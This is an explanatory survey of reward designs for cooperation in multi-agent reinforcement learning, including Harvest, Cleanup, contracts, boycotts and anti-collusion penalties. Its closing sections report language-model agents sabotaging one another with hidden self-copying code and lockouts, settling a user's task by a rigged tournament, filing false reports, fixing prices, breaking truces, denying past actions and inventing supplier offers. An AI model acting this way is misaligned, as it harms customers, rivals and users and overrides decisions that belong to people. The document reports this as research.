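McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. The idea comes from social psychology, where a person's "social value orientation" describes how they weigh their own outcomes against other people's. The researchers express the actual division as an angle and penalise any departure from the target:

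$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\rvert$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, smoothed over time when calculating the angle, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other agents' rewards. If the agent earns 4 and the others average 4, the angle is 45°. If the others average only 2, the angle is 27°, and if they average 8, it is 63°. An agent with a target of 45° receives the same penalty in the last two cases.

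The researchers call agents with a target of 0° selfish, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic. However, the formula penalises a 0° agent whenever the others earn anything, which gives it a slight incentive to keep their rewards low. But the weight $w$ was small, 0.2 in Harvest and 0.1 in Cleanup, and groups of 0° agents learned much as ordinary selfish agents do.

Each population had 30 agents, and five at a time played Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same reward.

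| Agents' targets | Harvest: group return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied around 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied around 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic groups earned a lot but divided it very unevenly. Even when every agent favours the others, some agents have to eat the apples, so a few specialised in eating while most worked for the group. Mohamed and colleagues saw a similar split in Cleanup among agents rewarded for one another's gains. Their most productive group ate 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

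McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps, because the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. Their experiment does not fully support this. They trained no uniform population with a target of 75°, so the mixed group's success in Cleanup may come from its average target rather than its variety. When both kinds of population averaged 45°, variety made little difference to the group's return in Cleanup, which was close to zero either way.

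Agents with higher targets behaved more considerately within the mixed groups. In Cleanup, they cleaned more, and they often went to clean while there were still apples to pick. In Harvest, they kept farther from other agents and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch.

But aiming for a ratio can also lead to attacks, because an agent with too small a share can improve the ratio by making others poorer. Demir and colleagues observed this in their unequal version of Harvest. When the targets were 45°, both types of agent fired equally often, but the low-reward agents aimed at the high-reward ones.

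### Diminishing reward: losing interest in more

A designer can also make strong agents less greedy without comparing anyone's rewards. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, multiplied each new reward by a factor that depends on how much the agent has earned recently:

$$R'_t = R_t \times F\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{W} R_{t-k}\right)$$

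In the recommended version, $F$ is 1 until the agent's total reward over the past $W$ steps passes a threshold, and 0 after that. An agent that had passed a threshold of 2 would get no reward for further apples until some of its recent ones dropped out of the total. The agent observes its own recent rewards, so it can learn when another apple will earn a reward.

The researchers tested the design in a small version of Gathering without a beam and in a game where agents chase a prey, not in Cleanup or Harvest. The stronger agent could move two squares in the time the weaker one moved one. With diminishing reward, the weaker agent got a larger share, but the stronger one usually still got more. The researchers wanted this result because they did not think agents with different abilities should end up equal.

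The strong agent held back only when apples were plentiful, because when they were scarce it rarely earned enough to reach the threshold. The design therefore protects weaker agents least during shortages, which is when they have the most to lose.

Making a fourth apple worthless would probably do little for Cleanup, because it does not reward cleaning, and an agent with fewer than three apples still has the same reason to let others clean. In Harvest, it might slow picking enough to save some patches. It also gives an agent no new reason to fire at a rival, because the formula does not include the rival's reward.

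### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both motives into one reward. For two agents with positive returns, it is

$$u = \big(a\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $a$ sets how selfish the agent is. When $\rho$ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As $\rho$ falls, the lower of the two returns counts for more, so the agent favors fairness more. The formula uses the agents' future returns, whereas inequity aversion uses the rewards they have already earned.

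The researchers chose $a = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ for Cleanup, which makes the agent more altruistic than the word "fairness" suggests, because it prefers a smaller share to an equal one. Its score is 5 when both agents get a return of 5, 3.2 when it gets 8 and the other gets 2, and 5.5 when it gets 2 and the other gets 8.

The formula has one clear advantage over inequity aversion and target ratios, which is that an agent cannot raise the score simply by lowering another agent's return.

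Wei and colleagues compared this reward with three others in a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They trained each kind of agent ten times.

| Reward | Points per step, both agents | Equality of points | Equality of cleaning | Points per use of the cleaning beam | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 9 of 10 |
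| Group average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 2 of 10 |

Agents rewarded with the group average cleaned almost as much as those with the combined reward, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Agents with the combined reward collected more apples for a similar amount of cleaning. With inequity aversion, the gap in points shrank mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. When the cleaning beam always worked, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs under the combined reward and three of ten under inequity aversion.

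Altruism and fairness had different effects. Lowering $a$ increased the total amount of cleaning, but when $a$ was extremely low, the agents again divided the work and the apples unequally. Lowering $\rho$ made the division of both more equal and had little effect on the total amount of cleaning.

In two-agent Harvest, the combined reward yielded 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the group average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. These figures come from a single random seed per method, so they are weaker evidence than those for Cleanup. Both games had only two agents, so the results don't show whether the method works when each agent has little influence on the rest.

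### What the agents have to observe

| Design | What the agent needs to know | How its own aim changes | Can making others poorer improve its score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Every agent's smoothed reward | It loses points for being ahead or behind | Yes, when it is behind |
| Social value orientation | The others' average reward | It loses points for missing its target share | Yes, when its share is too small |
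| Diminishing reward | Its own recent rewards | Further rewards lose their value for a while | No, except by competing for what it still wants |
| Altruism and fairness | The others' returns during training | It gives weight to the others' returns, up to more than its own | No |

An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes needs to know the other agents' rewards, which are easy to provide in a simulator but hard to obtain elsewhere. Mohamed and colleagues point out that car manufacturers have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to other companies' cars. They had each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply the same model to the other agents. This requires the other agents' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards.

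In five-agent Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards and the estimate of future returns than with the true rewards. With these estimates, each agent took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Their total was about 12% below that of the 1,530-apple group, whose poorest member got nothing.

But inequity aversion worked only when each agent could see the whole map. When agents saw only their surroundings, the reward estimates were still accurate, but the estimates of future returns were based on different parts of the map and showed gaps that did not exist.

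The method also assumes that agents have similar reward functions. When two of the five agents received 2 points per apple, the others could not tell. All the agents still ate about the same number of apples, so those two received about twice the return. Agents that knew the true rewards did no better at correcting this.

Demir and colleagues have agents tell one another their rewards when they meet, and pass on what they know about the rewards of agents out of sight. This removes the need for a central record, but every agent still has to report its own reward honestly.

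Information about equality can be useful even when equality is not part of the reward. Gallego asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a program for ten agents in a version of Cleanup. The group earned 1.79 points per step when the model received only average scores, and 2.75 when it also received measures such as equality. A low average can result from too little cleaning or too much, and the other measures helped distinguish these cases. As in the Gathering experiment, however, the agents shared one program and had no separate interests.

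### Can selfish agents exploit the others?

An agent that shares its apples or cleans the river may end up working for one that does neither. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Cleanup, where a dislike of being ahead worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. They call agents with this dislike "quite exploitable". A selfish agent receives no penalty for eating while others clean, and the cleaners' dislike of being ahead gives them no incentive to stop it.

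*Role Play* (2024), a study of agents that adapt to different partners, found that an adaptive agent learned to clean all the time when it played two-player Cleanup with a selfish partner.

In Harvest, one envious agent was enough to restrain four selfish ones because it could fine them. The same willingness to harm others that protected it from exploitation also made agents empty a neighbour's room for no gain. The combined reward of Wei and colleagues lacks this motive, and they report that their agents seldom punished free riders. Wei and colleagues did not test these agents with selfish partners, so how badly such partners could exploit them is unknown.

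The mixed populations of McKee and colleagues do not resolve the objection either. In the groups that averaged 75°, the targets had a standard deviation of at most about 11°, so almost no agents were close to selfish. Even so, in the populations the researchers examined, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and more of the reward went to others.

Diminishing reward has a similar weakness, because an agent that ignores the rule can take the apples that others leave. A follow-up, *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added a reward for agents that boycott those that do not comply.

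Agents that punish free riders can also be exploited. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) models ten agents that can each give up 1 point to add 3 points to a shared pot. Some contributors also give up 0.35 points to fine each agent that takes from the pot without contributing. A contributor that leaves the fining to others gets the same benefits and saves 0.35 points per free rider. Learning therefore favours contributors that don't punish, and once the punishers have gone, free riders take over.

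Dong and colleagues say inequity aversion avoids this problem because only the punished agent loses reward. But firing the fining beam takes 1 point from its user, so an agent that punishes others in Harvest still earns less than an equally productive one that leaves the punishing to it. It keeps firing because the designer built a dislike of being behind into its reward, which learning cannot change. If different developers build the agents, each has an incentive to leave that term out and rely on someone else's agent to punish.

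## Agents that pay, fine or shun one another

A designer who builds concern for others into an agent's reward relies on other developers to do the same. The alternative is to leave each agent's reward unchanged and let the agents change one another's incentives through payments, contracts, fines or exclusion, so that an agent gains by not harming others.

### Learning what to pay for

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed agents that learn when to pay one another. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network, called the incentive function, that sets its payments. This network takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and gives each of them a reward between zero and a fixed maximum, so agents can pay one another but cannot impose fines.

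It might seem simpler to add "pay" to the list of actions an agent can choose. But a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes. An ordinary learner looks for the benefits of an action within the same episode, so to such a learner a payment looks like a loss. Yang and colleagues' agents instead calculate how a payment affects the recipient's learning. If agent A pays agent B, the steps are:

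1. The agents play an episode, and A pays B for some of its actions.
2. B adds the payments to its own reward and updates its policy, changing the policy's parameters from $\theta_B$ to $\hat\theta_B$.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and A records its own reward from the game.
4. A calculates how a small change in its payments would have changed B's update, and how that change in B would have affected A's reward.
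5. A adjusts its incentive function to increase its reward, minus a charge for the payments it made, and the cycle repeats.

The fourth step multiplies two effects:

$$\frac{\partial J_A}{\partial \eta_A} = \frac{\partial \hat\theta_B}{\partial \eta_A}\cdot\frac{\partial J_A}{\partial \hat\theta_B}$$

Here $\eta_A$ stands for the parameters of A's incentive function and $J_A$ for A's return from the game in the second episode. If there are several recipients, A adds up the products for all of them. In the basic version, A has access to B's parameters. In a decentralised version, A estimates B's policy from B's behaviour, but still needs B's observations and rewards.

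The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to solve exactly. In the version Yang and colleagues use, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Defecting therefore always gains an agent 1 point and takes 2 from the other. If A pays $p_C$ when B cooperates and $p_D$ when B defects, B's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

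$$p_C - p_D - 1.$$

B becomes more cooperative once A's payment for cooperation ($p_C$) exceeds its payment for defection ($p_D$) by more than 1. Since B's cooperation is worth 2 points to A, A learns to raise $p_C$ and lower $p_D$. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation. Their proof doesn't deduct payments from the payer's reward, although A would still gain from a payment between 1 and 2 if the full amount were deducted.

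### Escape Room and Cleanup

In Escape Room, an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The best possible total is 9 points with two agents and 8 with three, because the three-agent version needs two agents to pull the lever. Yang and colleagues trained each kind of agent 20 times. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners with an added "pay" action succeeded only sometimes. Agents with incentive functions came close to the best total in both versions. The decentralised agents also succeeded, but learned more slowly.

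In two-agent Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected more apples than ordinary learners, which also learned to clean but then competed for the apples. They did better than agents penalised for being ahead, and came close to a central controller trained to maximise their joint reward.

The researchers paired the apple-eater with scripted partners at several points in training to see what it was paying for. For much of training, it paid more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. Later it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it had no more misses to learn from.

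In Cleanup, the researchers multiplied the charge for payments by 0.0001, so a payment of 2 points reduced the payer's objective by only 0.0002. A larger charge tended to drive payments to zero before either agent had learned what payments could achieve. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn which behaviour to reward, but it does not show that they would do so if they lost a full point for every point they gave away.

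Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might misuse its incentive function to exploit others, and say that how to prevent this is an open question. Their own results include something close to exploitation. In one version of Escape Room, only A could use the door and only B, an ordinary learner, could pull the lever. A rewarded B enough to establish the habit of pulling it, but did not always cover B's 1-point loss afterwards. B kept pulling the lever because it had mostly stopped trying other actions by then. Its average reward, including the rewards from A, was below the zero it would have got by doing nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with an incentive function learned to defect while rewarding an ordinary learner for cooperating.

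### Contracts that agents accept in advance

The recipients in those experiments could not refuse a payment or hold the payer to a promise. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on transfers before they play. One agent proposes a contract that states how much reward will move between agents in each situation. If all the agents accept, the contract binds them for the whole game, and the environment enforces it by making the transfers automatically. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. The contract changes what each action earns but does not forbid any action.

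Suppose two agents, A and B, share a workshop and earn 4 points each if neither blocks the other. An agent that blocks the other gains 1 point, and the other loses 2. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma above with 5 points added to each. The table also includes reward sharing, a different kind of agreement, and lists A's return first.

| Agreement | Neither blocks | Only A blocks | Both block |
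|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Contract: a blocker pays the other agent 1.5 | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 |
| Sharing: each keeps 60% of its reward and gives away 40% | 4, 4 | 3.8, 3.2 | 3, 3 |

Without an agreement, both agents block and each gets 3. Under the contract, each does better by not blocking, so each gets 4. Both therefore have a reason to accept the contract.

The fine of 1.5 works like a harm penalty with a weight of 0.75, because the blocker pays 0.75 for each of the 2 points the victim loses. Any fine above 1 would be enough. Unlike an ordinary harm penalty, the fine goes to the victim, and the agents consent to it.

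Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can resolve any social dilemma in which the agents observe the full state and the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium then has the highest possible total welfare. In these equilibria, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proposer only has to offer the others as much as they would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

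But this also means the proposer gets the whole gain. The problem is clearest when only one agent can do harm, for example if B can block A in the workshop but A cannot block B.

| Situation | A's return | B's return |
|---|---|---|
| B does not block | 4 | 4 |
| B blocks, with no contract | 2 | 5 |
| A proposes a contract and pays B 1 not to block | 3 | 5 |
| B proposes a contract and A pays 2 | 2 | 6 |

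Either contract raises total welfare from 7 to 8, but A still gets less than the 4 points it would have had if B had left it alone. The baseline for either contract is the game without an agreement, in which B blocks A. An agent that can do more harm can therefore demand a larger payment for stopping.

In a similar experiment, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars and loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can offer the cars a contract that takes effect when it merges. It pays each car behind it according to how far back that car is, and any car still ahead pays the ambulance. Contracts greatly improved the total reward compared with selfish training. But many people would say the cars should give way without payment, and a harm penalty could make them do so.

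Christoffersen and colleagues also tested groups of two, four and eight agents in other games. In Harvest, the contract charged an agent for taking an apple with few other apples nearby, and in Cleanup it paid an agent for each piece of waste removed. Standard training worked poorly in the larger Cleanup groups because an agent could not judge a contract before it had learned to play well under it. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. Agents trained this way did at least about as well as a central controller in Harvest, Cleanup and the ambulance game, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents rarely met and selfish learners did best.

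The agents chose only the size of the transfer. The researchers wrote the terms by hand, so someone had already worked out which actions were harmful. The guarantee also fails if several agents can make proposals. A limit on transfers could make the division fairer but might lower total welfare.

### How much reward agents have to share

Agents that share their rewards do not need to specify which actions are harmful. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent $i$ receives

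$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

In the workshop, an agent that refrains from blocking gives up 1 point, of which it would have kept $s$. The other agent gains 2 points and passes on a share of $1-s$. Refraining pays when

$$2(1-s) > s, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

An agent that keeps two thirds of its reward values the other agent's points half as much as its own. A harm penalty would also start to deter blocking at a weight of one half. The agents therefore don't have to value each other's returns equally.

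In Willis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gains the other player 3. Each player can therefore keep up to three quarters of its reward, giving the rest to the other, and still have no reason to defect. With three players, the limit falls to three fifths if the 3 points are split equally between the other two. Extending the paper's example to ten players by the same calculation gives a limit of one quarter.

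The decline depends on who affects whom. In another three-player game, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Each player can keep three quarters of its reward if it gives the other quarter to the one player whose actions affect it. Sharing equally with everyone would waste part of the incentive. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps, in which agents exchange shares of their reward for the whole episode.

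The agents must be able to bind themselves to the agreement, and a point must be worth the same to all of them. Each must also have an incentive to sign. If only B can block, equal sharing at 60% gives B a reason not to block, but B ends up with 4 points instead of the 5 it gets by refusing. Reward sharing is therefore easiest to agree on when all the agents can harm one another.

### Boycotting agents that break the rules

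Groups can also act against an agent that never agreed to anything. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a detector examines each agent's past rewards or actions and flags those that appear to be breaking a rule, such as a harvesting quota. Agents that follow the rules then receive the reward

$$R'_i = R_i - b \times (\text{average reward of the flagged agents}),$$

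where $b$ sets the strength of the boycott. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and there is one flagged agent. If another agent takes an apple that the flagged agent would otherwise have eaten, it gains 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the flagged agent's loss. If the detector flags two agents, the second gain falls to 0.25.

The researchers assumed that at least 80% of agents follow the rules from the start. In one experiment, they made eight of ten agents always comply and compared the payoffs of the other two when they followed or broke the rules. With the boycott in place, mutual compliance between those two became a Nash equilibrium.

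The boycott gives agents a direct reason to harm others, much like the one adversaries had when their reward was their own return minus the victim's. It targets only flagged agents, so it relies heavily on the detector's accuracy. An honest agent flagged by mistake would face the same treatment from most of the group.

### False reports among language-model agents

If agents decide whom to accuse, some may deliberately accuse rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this with language models in three simulations, where agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services, or fished a shared lake. Each group had a set of norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest system a single report permanently removed the target and reduced all its later rewards to zero. The beam in Gathering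 also removes its target, but only temporarily.

Half of the agents in each group were "bad" agents. The researchers trained some of these on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the simulations, and gave others instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to explicitly misusing the reporting system. The other half were "good" agents, which had matching training on harmless data or friendly instructions. A separate language model judged whether an agent had broken a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge in 81% to 89% of cases, depending on the simulation.

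The agents trained on unrelated bad data broke the norms more often than the good agents did. Their use of reports depended on the setting.

| Simulation | Reports by agents trained on bad data | Effect of removing everyone reported |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Many false reports | Good agents removed almost as fast as bad ones |
| Chatbot services | Many false reports | Good agents removed almost as fast as bad ones |
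| Fishing | Mostly accurate | Bad agents removed faster |

Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the difference is strategic. A marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing one that takes too many fish, so self-interest leads it to report real offenders. Some bad agents in the study wrote in their reasoning that they would use reports to eliminate competitors, although their training never involved reports. A few tried to recruit others to file reports, or threatened rivals.

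In the social media and chatbot simulations, agents told only to win at all costs filed slightly more false reports than good agents did. Agents with hostile instructions came close to the level of the specially trained agents there only when the instructions hinted at misusing the system. In the fishing simulation, even the agents told only to win filed far more false reports than the specially trained ones.

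Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that consider an agent's whole record instead of a single report. These systems estimate how reliable each agent is, and lower the estimate by larger amounts when an agent keeps filing false reports. The best one removed good agents half as often as the simple system while removing bad agents at the same rate. The most consistent system across simulations combined a reliability estimate with escalating penalties, though no system was best in every simulation.

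False reports therefore do not rule out enforcement by the agents themselves, but accusers need to face some risk. Under the simple reporting system, a false report carried no penalty.

### Retaliation that keeps prices high

Even accurate punishment can do harm if the rule it enforces is bad. For example, two sellers face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma when both earn more by keeping prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. A contract or an exchange of rewards could help them keep prices high, and retaliation can do so without any explicit agreement. The sellers' combined return rises, but customers lose. A measure of total welfare that covers only the agents would miss this loss, because the customers are not agents in the game.

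*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies how learning agents sustain high prices. In an invented example, each seller earns 10 per round at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one round, but its rival then starts a price war in which both earn 7 for four rounds. Undercutting would gain the seller 5 and then lose it 12, so it keeps its price high only because its rival would retaliate.

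The researchers' remedy is a penalty on having a policy that retaliates. It compares how a seller chooses prices after its rival has undercut with how it chooses them otherwise:

$$r'_j = r_j - \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_j(a \mid \text{rival undercut}) - \pi_j(a \mid \text{rival did not})\big|$$

The sum runs over all the prices $a$ that seller $j$ can choose. If the seller normally charges the high price 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time after a rival's price cut, the difference is 0.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the seller loses 0.35 in every round, even when the rival hasn't just cut its price, so the penalty applies to the threat of a price war as well as to the price war itself.

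The researchers prove a limited result for two sellers. If $\lambda$ is above a certain threshold and learning settles on an equilibrium of the type in which sellers punish deviations from an agreed path, that equilibrium contains no actual punishment. The proof does not show that learning will settle, or that prices will be competitive. Both sellers could charge the monopoly price in every round, whatever the other did, without incurring the penalty.

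To make this less likely, the full method, called CURB, also trains each agent on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not react. The researchers have no proof that this leads to competitive prices, but it worked in their experiments. The table gives the average collusion index for two sellers over 20 runs, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

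| Treatment | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Training on a platform that decides which seller to show by current price | 0.07 |
| Training on a platform that also considers past prices | 0.04 |
| CURB, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.003 |
| CURB, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.002 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. The near-zero index therefore depends on the invented experiences, which have no guarantee. The proof may not explain the penalty's effect either, because a rough calculation from the reported prices (not in the paper) puts the threshold for $\lambda$ at at least about 1, and the successful experiments used weights below that.

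A direct test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price. Without the penalty, its rival cut its price too, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. With the penalty alone, at $\lambda = 0.5$, the rival did not respond. The full method also brought the index close to zero with three sellers and in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices. It substantially reduced collusion among deep Q-networks.

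But sellers in a competitive market also respond to a rival's price cut. The main experiments kept costs and demand fixed, so a competitive seller could charge the same price in every round. In a changing market, the penalty might discourage a seller from matching a lower price that benefits customers. It could also weaken useful retaliation, such as the fines that protected the apples in Harvest. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that the designer can choose which behaviour counts as a deviation, and so aim the penalty at coordination that harms outsiders. Sellers have little reason to adopt the penalty, since they earn more by colluding, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

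## Language-model agents that obstruct one another

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave three copies of one language model incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same application's backend, the part that runs on a server, in a different programming language. The agents worked on separate virtual machines, the backend was on a fourth, and at first no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

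Only one rewrite could replace the original, so an agent that completed its task undid the work of the other two, even though nobody had asked the agents to compete or to harm anyone.

The players in Gathering learned to tag rivals over thousands of episodes, but these agents received no reward to learn from during the test. Their behaviour came from their instructions, the situation and their earlier training.

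### How incompatible orders led to sabotage

All the models quickly assumed that someone was impeding them on purpose. The interference was real, but the other agents were only following their own orders. Each agent then began to protect its own work and sabotage the others', which gave the others more reason to suspect hostility.

The sabotage grew more aggressive. Agents cut off one another's access to the server, repeatedly shut down competing programs, and hid their own programs or disguised them as another agent's. Some of the malicious code copied itself. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' access might harm real colleagues, but weighed that possible harm against the prospect of agents endlessly replacing one another's work.

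Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

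That 98% measures how the conflicts ended and gives little indication of how much harm the agents did first. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force, and the agents agreed on a truce only after the lockout was reversed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner. Similarly, the larger networks in Gathering were better at hitting a moving rival.

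In many of the successful truces, agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to decide. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up the task their users had set them. This was far less destructive than a lockout, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

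Anthropic suspects that two things help end such conflicts: considering what the other agents are trying to do, and stopping to consult a human when orders turn out to be ambiguous. It proposed these explanations after seeing the results. The models differ in many ways, and the experiment did not vary either factor separately.

### When every copy makes the same choice

Agents can also obstruct one another without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

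Asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. The harm resembles congestion on Pigou's narrow road, and a charge for each request could reduce it, as a toll does. Measuring the harm would require comparing the 117 jobs with the number the system could have accepted from agents that waited their turn. The number of rejected requests doesn't measure the harm, because most were repeats.

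Copies of one model are especially prone to obstructing one another because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be copies of Claude. It suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

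Similar behaviour can benefit the agents at the expense of others. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list when they didn't.

### Vending-Bench Arena: competitors that make and break agreements

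In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several agents compete by running simulated vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another. The test is based on Vending-Bench 2, in which a single agent runs a machine for a simulated year, managing stock, prices, suppliers and customers. The score in that version is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent in the Arena is also scored on its own balance, so a rival's loss doesn't directly improve its score.

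An agent can still profit from a rival's loss. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a run from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied having done so, and sold snacks at a high markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

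In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. The balances below come from TechFeed, and the other figures come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which reports on Andon Labs' post.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
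|---|---|---|---|
| Final balance | about $7,400 | about $7,000 | about $3,200 |
| Truces broken, all runs | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Refunds to customers, six runs | $655 | $8.54 | – |

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the standard version of the simulation, in which Opus 5 had no rivals.

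One of Sol's broken agreements shows why cheating was profitable. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

In an invented example, 300 customers all buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly if prices are equal. If every agent charges $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and earns $192, while the others earn nothing until they notice.

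But the number of broken price agreements shows only which agents were unreliable partners, not which did the most harm. The agents that kept the agreement lose sales to Sol, and if the baseline is a market where everyone had been free to set prices, they lose them partly because Sol misled them. Customers, though, are better off when a cartel breaks down. If all three agents had kept their word, the table would show no broken truces, and customers would have paid more.

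Opus 5's pressure on its rivals is a clearer concern. Vending Times reports that it tried to become their wholesaler and used discounts and pricing pressure against them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a similar plan by an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. An agent in that position could harm its rival at any time, as could the agent with the only key in the factory.

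Opus 5 also made up rival offers when it negotiated with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but then proposed minimum prices and a division of products among the sellers, as TechRepublic reports.

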